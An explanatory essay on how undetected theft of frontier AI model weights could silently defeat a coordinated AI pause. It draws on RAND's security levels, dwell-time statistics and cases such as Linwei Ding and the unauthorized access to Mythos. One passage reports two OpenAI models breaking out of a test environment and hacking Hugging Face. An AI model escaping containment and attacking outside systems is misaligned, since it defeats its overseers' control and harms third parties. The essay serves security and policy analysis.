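# Undetected theft of AI model weights and the silent failure of a coordinated AI pause

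## How can a pause fail without anyone knowing?

A coordinated AI pause is an agreement among developers or states to stop or limit the development of more capable AI for a time. Supporters want that time for safety research, for legislation, or for societies to adjust. Any such agreement leaves the strongest existing models with the companies that built them, on the assumption that the models will stay there. If a thief copies one, the owner still has a working original, so unless somebody notices the copying, every member of the agreement will go on believing that the pause holds.

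### What a thief would take, and who might want it

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model processes huge amounts of data, and the final values are called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, estimated that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their day, take up terabytes of storage. It also cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

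Besides the weights and the chips, a thief needs the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights. An engineer can memorize it, many employees have to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. So getting the weights is the main obstacle for an outsider who wants a working copy.

Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of data out of a protected system. It leaves the original file in place and unaltered, so checking the file afterwards won't reveal the theft. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in early 2024. Both leaks became news, but nobody can list any copies that thieves kept private.

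States are the most capable thieves. RAND put their high-priority operations at the top of its ranking of attackers. These operations are rare, expensive, secret, and tailored to a single target. A rival company has less practice at breaking in but would know how to use a copy. The third group is insiders, the employees and contractors who already have some access. RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them government security staff and senior people at AI companies. They disagreed about what the best-equipped states can do, but they broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. The kinds of thief overlap, since a state can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. All three methods are on RAND's list of 38 ways to get at a model's weights.

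RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on its ranking of attackers. SL1 is the protection that practically any technology company has, and it should stop amateurs. SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for an easy target, and SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand the routine operations of the leading state cyber services, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the very best of them. Each level includes the protection of those below it. A company at SL3 may therefore be well defended by commercial standards and still, by definition, be vulnerable to a capable state that wants its model. Because the levels measure how hard a theft would be, a laboratory's having reached SL4 is not evidence of whether a theft has already happened there.

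### The pauses now under discussion

During 2026, the idea of slowing down gained support inside AI companies. The main obstacle is competition. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described a consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies, appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,224 signatures by the time the blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted only the option of a pause (Nolan 2026,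 *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, went further on 30 November 2026 and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a laboratory show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This would slow the work at certain points without ending it, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they named no first limit, nobody to check compliance, and no penalty for a breach.

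In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing critic of the race to build advanced AI, published a draft treaty to stop that work (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but people could keep using today's models. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt might last for decades.

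*AI 2040: Plan A* recommends mostly slowing AI development, with a halt near the end of the plan. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published the scenario in July 2026. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the group's announcement. Companies keep training models under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the companies halt at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause of a couple of years, which leaves out the long period of supervised growth.

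Plan A would make an unusual amount of information public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". This openness would be useful because outsiders could check the companies' safety work. But it would also reveal the architecture and training methods, so a thief would need only the weights and chips.

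MIRI's draft has a different gap. Its inspectors would track AI chips and monitor researchers, which is a sound way to catch a large new training run but would not track a copied file of model weights. If the copy ends up on chips that the inspectors never found, the pause can be broken even if their reports on all the other chips are accurate.

### Intact, broken, or broken in silence

Under any of these arrangements, somebody will be guarding models that they have agreed not to release or build on. In a small example from July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan reported that OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model, encrypted it, and restricted researchers' access to it. The model still exists, and someone has to keep it safe for as long as it does. In a pause, the holding period is the time spent guarding a withheld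 model.

At any given moment a pause is in one of three states:

- **Intact:** no outsider has a copy that matters.
- **Failed and known to have failed:** the owner caught the theft, or the copy came to light elsewhere.
- **Failed and believed intact:** a theft has defeated the purpose of the pause, and the parties do not know it. This is a silent failure.

A theft does not always cause the pause to fail, because a thief who cannot run the model, or who already has one as good, may gain very little from it. A false alarm about a theft may damage trust between the parties, but it gives nobody a model.

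A pause that has silently failed looks the same to its participants as an intact one. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable but argued for a slower pace. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as adding that no security incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but a company can vouch only for the incidents it knows about. An honest developer whose weights had been stolen a year earlier without its knowledge could have written the same sentence.

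Suppose a pause begins in January 2028, and one developer holds back a model whose weights fill two terabytes.

| Date | Event | The pause in fact | What the parties believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | The pause begins | Intact | Intact |
| March 2029 | Entry: agents of a state outside the agreement log in with a contractor's password | Intact | Intact |
| June 2029 | Copying: the weights leave at one megabyte per second, which takes 23 days | Intact, since nobody has used the copy yet | Intact |
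| January 2030 | Use: a covert project, a secret AI programme that evades the pause, runs the model and starts to build a better one | Failed | Intact |
| September 2032 | Discovery: a defector describes the project | Failed | Failed |

In this example, the detection delay, the time from when the weights are copied to when their owner finds out, is 39 months. The pause is in silent failure for the last 32 of those months. The dates are invented but plausible. RAND wrote that most advanced persistent threats (long, skilled intrusions of the kind states run) go on for years before anyone discovers them.

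For those 32 months, the members leave models untrained and products unsold and give up whatever lead they had, while the party they most needed to restrain is free to work. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The members in the example hold back for more than twenty times as long.

They also do nothing about the theft, because they don't know it happened. MIRI's draft provides for diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans against a violator, and for disrupting the violator's AI development if those fail, but none of this can start until somebody knows there is a violator. If the stolen model is good at finding flaws in software, nobody hurries to repair the systems it could attack. The contractor's password also still works, so the intruders can come back for whatever the developer holds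 next. If the developer had noticed the copying in July 2029, the members would have had six months to act before the covert project got going.

Members who know about a theft can still decide to hold back, and they can put pressure on the thief while they do. If the theft goes undetected, they make that decision on a false premise that only the thief can recognize. A known failure could still arguably be worse, because news of the theft might wreck the agreement and send every member back to racing. For someone who fears superintelligence from any source, one covert project could be less dangerous than ten open ones. This argument has some force, especially if the covert project is short of chips and moves slowly, but it relies on luck.

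### Why time favours the thief

RAND's experts scored each method of attack by how likely a single operation was to succeed. RAND noted that where many attempts are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than that score. A longer holding period is riskier because it allows more attempts. A six-week delay allows a few. Plan A runs for eleven years from the deal to superintelligence, and MIRI's halt might have to last through several generations of staff, each with its own disgruntled employees and new chances for a foreign intelligence service to place or recruit someone.

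Attack methods also change. RAND expected attackers to invent new ones and existing ones to become easier to use, and gave examples of techniques that states had developed years or decades before anyone else found them. A state that has already paid for its tools and teams can also try again at little extra cost. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms improve, so a stolen copy that needs a giant data centre to exploit at the start of a pause may need much less hardware by the end.

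The kind of pause also affects how long a stolen copy stays valuable. If companies keep advancing under a rising ceiling, as in Plan A, a copy stolen early gradually falls behind what everyone may legally use. Under a complete stop, the best model at the start is still the best that any member has ten years later, so it remains worth stealing throughout.

Defenders can use the time as well, which was the point of Anthropic's delay. A withheld model has no customers to serve, so its owner can cut it off from the network far more thoroughly than a model on sale. Even for models in use, Plan A calls for searching everyone who enters or leaves the data centre and for connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. At about three kilobytes per second, the two terabytes in the example would take twenty years. Measures like these could make a theft in the eighth year of a pause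 much less likely than one in the first, but they cannot undo a theft from the first year. The chance that a copy has already got out can level off as security improves, but it does not fall just because time has passed without an alarm.

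## When does a stolen copy defeat a pause?

A stolen copy of a model's weights defeats a pause only if it lets somebody do what the members wanted to prevent, and members want different things. Some mainly want to keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. Others want to stop anyone from building a stronger one. Governments also won't want to fall behind a rival because they kept to the agreement. A theft can defeat one of these aims and leave the other two largely intact.

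The damage also depends on how soon the thief could have built a comparable model itself. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. By those estimates, a third country that steals the best American model early in the pause gains about two years, but it gains almost nothing if it has already built a comparable model by the time of the theft.

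### After the copy

To run the model, a thief needs chips with enough memory to hold it. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as the unit for counting AI hardware, has 80 gigabytes. The two-terabyte model in the earlier example would fill 25 H100s, but running it would take about 32 because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the model but usually makes its output somewhat worse.

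Thieves need a few skilled engineers to run a stolen copy, but not a research laboratory. The model's safety training won't delay them for long. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that thieves could retrain the model to stop refusing requests and then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development.

Building a better model is much harder. The weights reveal the architecture but, in Banerjee's view, little else about how the developer made the model. If the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief may be able to extract research secrets by asking the model for them. Intruders who could reach the weights have also probably taken many of those secrets directly. The thief still needs people who can understand and extend the work, and Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research.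 A large state can find some of them, but a criminal gang would struggle to find any.

Training a successor also takes far more computing than running the stolen model. Restricting access to chips is therefore an obvious way to try to limit what a thief can do.

### Sixteen chips or half a million

Under MIRI's draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to equipment that a fairly small company could afford.

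The table gives a rough estimate of how much this would limit a thief. It assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak, and that one copy of the two-terabyte model occupies 32 chips. The last column gives the time for a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft.

| H100-equivalents | Copies running at once, if the chips do nothing else | Time for a run of 10^26 operations |
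|---|---|---|
| 16 | None, unless compressed | 500 years |
| 100,000 | 3,100 | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 15,600 | 6 days |
| 1.5 million | 47,000 | 2 days |

Nobody could train a successor with sixteen chips by current methods. Even a run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations would take about five years.

The rule would do less to stop people from using the stolen model. A compressed copy would fit on sixteen chips, and an uncompressed one might too. The H200, a later Nvidia chip with the same computing speed as the H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them could hold a little over two terabytes. If the treaty counts H100 equivalents by speed, it puts no real limit on memory. A training run needs approval once it reaches 10^22 operations, which sixteen chips could do in about 18 days, and removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than that. One slow copy can do much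 less than many copies could, but it can still search software for flaws around the clock.

Inspectors could also miss a stolen copy running in a monitored facility. According to Scher and colleagues, monitoring would start by establishing whether chips are running existing models, which the treaty permits, or training new ones. A stolen model is an existing model, so a company or ministry could use one in a facility that passes this check, unless inspectors can also tell which model is running.

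### How much hardware could a covert project hide?

All of this assumes that the inspectors know where the chips are. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a supplement on covert projects, in which one team member's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5% of the world's AI computing power, or compute. The team's 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4%. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently but still gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The team thinks a secret American project could probably hide a similar share, but it has studied that case less closely.

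In Astral Codex Ten's account, the two governments locate 98.5% of existing chips. That leaves 1.5% for a cheat, slightly above the top of the team's interval.

In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so half a per cent is about a million chips. In the branch where China cheats, the AI Futures Project assumed about 500,000. That is far above MIRI's limit of 16, and enough for training runs larger than MIRI's draft would allow anyone to do.

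The same share of today's hardware, half a per cent, would be much smaller, at 100,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cited a worldwide total of 20 million and put China's supply at about 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

Smugglers have already moved more than that. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them. The trade continues. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, traced restricted Nvidia chips through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

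The comparison is unfair to Plan A in one respect, because smugglers only had to get past export controls and were selling into a country where no foreign inspector was counting chips. Many of the smuggled chips are presumably scattered among commercial buyers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether a country can concentrate enough compute in one laboratory. A covert project would have to do that without attracting attention. Even so, the smuggling record is a reason to take the upper half of the team's range seriously.

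One of Plan A's authors estimates a risk of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the members to act. This is a personal, all-things-considered judgement about all covert projects, whether or not they start with stolen weights. The author is more worried that the deal will break down or badly degrade, and a colleague puts the chance of that at about 50% over the first ten years.

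### Can a stolen model make up for missing chips?

A reader of Plan A objected to its account of cheating. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived about a year after the pause took effect, so the reader asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do the same work.

The AI Futures Project answered that compute drives progress and the covert project has very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project has. If progress were proportional to chips, the project would need 200 years to match one year of that work. An estimate of a decade or so must already include large gains from other sources, such as algorithms the project picks up from open research.

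Other sources support the argument that chip controls make stolen weights of limited use. Anthropic, which favours export controls, calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. In the discussion of Plan A, one commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, which would make it hard for a small project to make up for scarce chips with better algorithms. Another said that, as they understood it, most chips fail after about five years of use. If so, most of the chips in a hidden stock that nobody could replenish would have failed by about halfway through the pause.

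The opposing view is that a thief could use the stolen model to speed up AI research. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes its developer's AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could use it the same way and might leap ahead. With 500,000 chips, the covert project could run about 15,600 copies of the two-terabyte model, which would give it a large research staff without open recruitment.

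The full fivefold gain would cut ten years of work to two, but the covert project would gain less than that. The fivefold figure comes from a laboratory with plenty of chips for experiments, whereas the covert project's copies would spend much of their time waiting for results, and every chip that runs a copy is unavailable for training. Even so, saving two or three years might be enough to finish first, because Astral Codex Ten puts the covert project's time at "somewhere north of a decade", and Plan A reaches superintelligence about ten years after its pause takes full effect.

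Scher and colleagues built their treaty around chips, yet they also think that once AI can do AI research, the feedback might produce superintelligence within months or a couple of years. They judged their proposal technically sufficient for the AI of 2025 but warned that further advances would make it less effective. One critic of Plan A expects researchers to find a learning method so efficient that modest hardware is enough for superhuman AI. Chip limits would then fail against everyone, and a covert project with thousands of capable AI researchers would be well placed to find the method and keep it secret.

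People who trust chip controls assume that hidden compute stays around or below 1% of the world's total, that research needs large experiments at almost every step, and that the stolen model is only a helpful assistant. People who fear the stolen model assume that it can do most of a researcher's job and that many useful experiments are small. They also assume that a few hundred thousand chips are enough for a project with that kind of help, though they can still think compute is important.

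If a model merely assists researchers, advocates of chip controls seem to have the stronger argument about further development. If it could run a research programme largely by itself, chip controls would delay further development, but nobody knows for how long. Unfortunately, such a model is also the most likely to frighten governments into a pause.

The answer also depends on the design of the pause. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, a defender of Plan A said that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage while everyone else was advancing under supervision, but might give more in a total shutdown. By 2040, the defender argued, the hidden project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times better and be a few years from automating AI research, while nobody else had advanced. A commenter who preferred the shutdown replied that a secret superintelligence would also have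 less to seize in that world, because there would be no huge data centres or robot factories.

### Four thieves

Suppose China has joined the pause and steals a model from an American laboratory, or the other way round. A party of this size already has engineers and strong models of its own, so the danger of misuse rises only a little. The theft mainly upsets the balance between the parties, because even an unused copy would let the thief start level with the leader if the deal collapsed. It threatens the pause's aim of preventing further development only if the thief also has hidden chips, since inspectors are watching its other chips.

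How much the lost balance matters depends on the deal. Under Plan A, everyone gets access to the models trained below the shared ceiling, so a thief mostly gains the freedom to use one unobserved. If a freeze instead leaves one side ahead, a stolen copy wipes out the lead. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's team expects China to accept a deal partly because an enforced tie is better than losing. An American government that discovered it had lost its lead to theft would be less willing to accept a tie.

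A theft by a capable state outside the agreement can do the most damage. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the leading cyber-espionage organizations as having more than 1,000 staff and access to government computing infrastructure. They can spend years hacking, recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware, all at the same time. No inspector visits such a state's data centres, so the members can limit its chips only through export controls and pressure. With enough chips, it can misuse the model and build on it, both of which the pause is meant to prevent. The members stay level with one another, but they all lose ground to the outsider.

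Few countries could go that far. A state with 3,200 H100s could run a hundred copies of the two-terabyte model, which is plenty for espionage or for helping to design weapons. But a training run of 10^26 operations would take it about two and a half years. Against such a thief, the pause has so far prevented further development but not dangerous use.

A criminal group would want the model for break-ins and extortion. It needs tens of chips and a handful of engineers for this, and it has no realistic prospect of training a successor. The theft therefore changes neither the balance between the parties nor the state of the art. It undermines only the aim of preventing dangerous use, but that is the aim that matters if the members withheld the model because it was so good at breaking into computers. The group might also sell its copy. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million,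 but doubts that the weights would be worth that much if freely available models were only a couple of months behind. After a sale, both the group and an outside state would have the model.

If an insider publishes the weights, perhaps believing that AI should be open to all, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and nobody can recall it. Preventing dangerous use then depends on controlling hardware and fixing weaknesses in whatever the model could attack. Even lawful use of published models is hard to monitor. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese models with downloadable weights, and that much of this use is difficult to track. People running a forbidden model would try harder to hide it.

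Publication does less harm to the other two aims. Every covert project gets the same head start, but each still needs chips to train a successor. The developer's country loses its lead, though no single rival gains an exclusive one. The members will also probably hear about the publication within days, so they will know the pause has failed and can respond. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish a model it had stolen, because exposure of the theft would harm it diplomatically.

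## How long do thefts of secrets stay unnoticed?

Nobody has statistics on how long thefts of model weights stay hidden, because hardly any have been discovered. The closest substitutes are records of computer break-ins in general and a few cases at AI companies.

### Two weeks or four months

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins for the organizations affected. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, counted from an intruder's first entry to discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

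The 14-day figure is a poor guide to the theft of weights because some of the criminals in the sample want their victims to notice them, while a spy has no reason to. In ransomware cases, where attackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment, the attackers themselves informed the victim 44% of the time, which ended the dwell time on a day they chose.

The overall median also depends on the mix of cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and the North Korean workers, so companies may not have become slower at catching any one kind of intruder.

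Mandiant also recorded who found the first evidence. Victims found it themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did in the remaining 14%. Among the cases that attackers didn't announce, outsiders noticed before the victim did in about 40%. Some of these victims would have caught the intruder eventually, but we can't know how many.

A laboratory probably can't count on as much outside help. Security firms often recognize an intrusion because they have seen the same tools at another victim. An operation that a state tailored to one laboratory would give them much less to recognize.

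Whether 122 days is too long depends on how fast an intruder can copy the weights. In the earlier example the copying took 23 days, so an intruder with 122 days could copy the model five times. An intruder caught after 14 days could have taken at most about 60% of it. Over the slow connection described earlier, at three kilobytes per second, an intruder would copy less than 2% of the file in 122 days. A laboratory that slows copying down this much can be fairly slow to notice intruders and still lose little of the model, provided they have no faster way to get it out.

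### The thefts that never enter the statistics

All these figures describe detected intrusions. A case enters Mandiant's data only if somebody notices the intruder, the victim calls in Mandiant, and the investigators can work out when the intruder got in. An undetected intrusion has no discovery date, so it has no dwell time and cannot affect the median.

Suppose 100 thefts occur. Victims discover 60 of them, after a median delay of four months, and never discover the other 40. Investigators know only about the 60, so they publish a median of four months.

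Ranking all 100 thefts from the quickest discovery to the slowest, with the 40 undiscovered ones last, puts the median between the 50th and 51st. The true median is therefore roughly the time it took to discover 50 of the other 60 thefts, or 83%. That time depends on how spread out the discoveries are. If the number of those 60 still undiscovered halves every four months, it is a little over ten months, but it could be a good deal longer if a few cases take years to discover.

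In general, let *u* be the share of thefts that nobody ever discovers, and let *F(t)* be the share of the discovered thefts that come to light within time *t*. The median over all thefts is the value of *t* at which

(1 − *u*) × *F(t)* = 1/2.

As *u* approaches one half, the median grows without limit. Beyond that point no value of *t* solves the equation, because the typical theft is never discovered. The table uses the same assumption about how quickly thefts are discovered.

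| Thefts never discovered, out of 100 | Published median | Median over all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 20 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 40 | 4 months | 10 months |
| 45 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 60 | 4 months | None, since most thefts stay hidden |

The published median is the same in every row, so we can't use it to tell which row is correct. Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage has the same problem. We don't know what share of espionage intrusions are never detected. If it is a fifth, the true median would be about 173 days, and if it is two-fifths, about 315 days.

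Growth in the number of thefts makes this worse. If the same number of thefts happened every year, newly discovered old thefts would make up for recent ones still hidden, and only those never discovered would be missing. But if thefts double every year, the ones discovered this year after a three-year delay come from a year with an eighth as many thefts, so slow discoveries look much rarer than they will turn out to be.

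Delays in discovery matter particularly for AI, because few people had much reason to steal a language model before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If a theft in early 2023 takes five years to discover, we won't know about it until 2028. So we can't infer how common such thefts are from the lack of known cases so far.

A company that catches an intruder within an hour may deal with the problem itself and never call Mandiant, and leaving out such cases pushes up the median dwell time. Investigators also date the first entry from whatever traces survive, so if the earliest traces are gone, the measured dwell time is too short. The net effect of these two biases is unclear, and the data still exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered.

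RAND says that most advanced persistent threats go on for years before discovery, which is hard to reconcile with the median of 122 days for Mandiant's espionage cases. The two may describe different groups. Mandiant's cases presumably include many less skilled spies, and it reports that some intruders stay for over a year, including those who used a tool called BRICKSTORM and stayed 393 days on average. The skilled minority is the main concern for a laboratory holding one of the world's best models, and is also the group most likely to be missing from the data.

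### From entry to copying to certainty

The parties to a pause need to know the detection delay, which, unlike dwell time, starts only when the copying begins. In the earlier example, the dwell time was 42 months and the detection delay was 39.

Dwell time and the time a theft stays unnoticed can differ much more than this. An intruder might spend a year looking for the weights and then copy them in the week before discovery. The dwell time would be a year, but the owner would learn of the theft within days. With an employee, the date of entry is little help in working out when a theft happened, because the employee came in legitimately and may have worked honestly for years before taking anything.

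A company may also find and remove an intruder without learning whether the intruder took the weights. The dwell time has then ended, but the detection delay also includes the time from finding the intruder to knowing for certain what they took.

A theft can stay unnoticed for a long time because companies commonly keep their logs, the automatic records of activity on their systems, for only 90 days. If an intrusion is discovered after 122 days, the logs from the first month are already gone. In the earlier example, the oldest surviving logs would date from about three years after the copying. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, notes in *M-Trends 2026* that a company in this position cannot establish how the intruder got in or the full extent of the intrusion.

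Some intruders also deliberately destroy the evidence. Mandiant describes attackers who clear system logs and disguise their changes to files, which can make it nearly impossible to work out when they stole data. A company in this position may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so. Similarly, a developer in a pause may have to tell the other members that its best model may have been stolen, with no prospect of ever knowing for certain.

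### Nineteen months at Google

The case of Linwei Ding has unusually exact dates because it went to trial. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres, which gave him legitimate access to confidential documents.

Ding started copying material from Google's files on 21 May 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). He copied it into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google monitored and logged certain data transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. He kept uploading until 2 May 2023. He spent about five of those months in China, where he helped raise money for a start-up, and a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as though he was at work.

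Google's monitoring did detect one of Ding's uploads, when he copied more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. A Google investigator questioned him within six days. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the more than 500 files he had already taken. He resigned on 26 December.

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared the month before at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of his own AI company. Its staff then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Nineteen months had passed since the first upload. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

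Google had the records the whole time but no reason to search them until one came from outside the company, because Ding had to advertise himself to investors. Even after Google caught him in the act on a smaller scale, it took another three weeks to find the larger theft. If Google had kept only 90 days of logs, the search would have reached back to about the end of September 2023 and missed every upload in the first series.

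Establishing how much he had taken took longer. In the March 2024 indictment, prosecutors cited more than 500 files. By February 2025, fourteen months after the discovery, the U.S. Department of Justice put the number at more than 1,000. Some of the increase may be due to prosecutors choosing to include more files rather than finding new ones.

A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September the judge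 sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding was still appealing when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network in October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The parties to a pause would badly want to know whether a thief was working for a state. In this case, investigators had the suspect, his accounts and his messages to investors, but the two sides still disputed this for more than two years after the theft was discovered.

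Ding took documents about chips and data-centre software, not weights. A theft of weights should be easier to notice, because the two-terabyte model would be tens of thousands of times larger than a few thousand pages of documents and too large to copy into a notes application. RAND points out in a later report on protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, that a company can keep its weights in one place and secure them, but the insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

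However, Ding was not an expert spy. He used his own accounts, left a trail in his employer's logs and pitched his company in public, all of which an intelligence service would try to avoid. The large size of a weights file makes theft easier to detect, while a thief's skill makes it harder, and one well-documented case can't show which matters more. I would not treat Ding's 19 months as either a typical delay or an upper limit.

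### Cases that came out because somebody talked or posted

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was good at finding weaknesses in software. It gave about 40 companies access so they could strengthen their own security. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Its sources were documents and a person familiar with the matter.

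One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The members still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems (The Next Web, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*). It is unclear whether the company had noticed anything before reporters contacted it.

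These people never had the weights. They sent requests to a model on computers they did not control, so Anthropic or its supplier could shut them out. Nobody can do that to a thief who has copied the file. The case is still relevant to a pause because the developer was deliberately withholding the model, and the restriction failed on the first day.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. This is a guess based on how easy the access was, and Lindner offered no direct evidence. It is reasonable for access to the model, because Lindner pointed out that thousands of people at the 40 companies could probably use it, which makes some leak almost inevitable. It is much weaker for the weights, which those companies did not need to hold. A developer in a strict pause could also avoid the problem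 by giving no outsiders access.

The two public leaks of weights that RAND counted came to light even more simply, because the models were posted online. Meta released its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a public download link. In January 2024 a model of unknown origin appeared online, and within days Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a Mistral customer had leaked it. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so no one had to break into a laboratory to get them.

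The delays were short for Meta and Mistral because the leakers published the files, which alerted the companies just as a ransom note alerts a ransomware victim.

The other cases also surfaced because somebody sought attention or talked. Ding looked for investors, and somebody in or near the Mythos group spoke to a reporter. A state that steals a model for its own use needs no publicity, so the known cases are mostly the kinds of theft that threaten a pause least.

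### The public record in December 2026

No leading laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its current models' weights by December 2026. American companies were instead complaining publicly about distillation, in which a rival trains a model on their models' answers (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

The absence of news about a theft may mean that none happened, that one went unnoticed, or that a company noticed one and kept quiet, either to protect its reputation or because investigators asked it to. An outsider can't tell which of these is true from the lack of news alone.

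Even an owner that intends to disclose a theft may take a while to do so. Google discovered Ding's main theft at the end of December 2023, after it had stayed hidden for 19 months. Prosecutors filed the indictment more than two months later, on 5 March 2024, so about 21 months passed between the first copy and the public charges.

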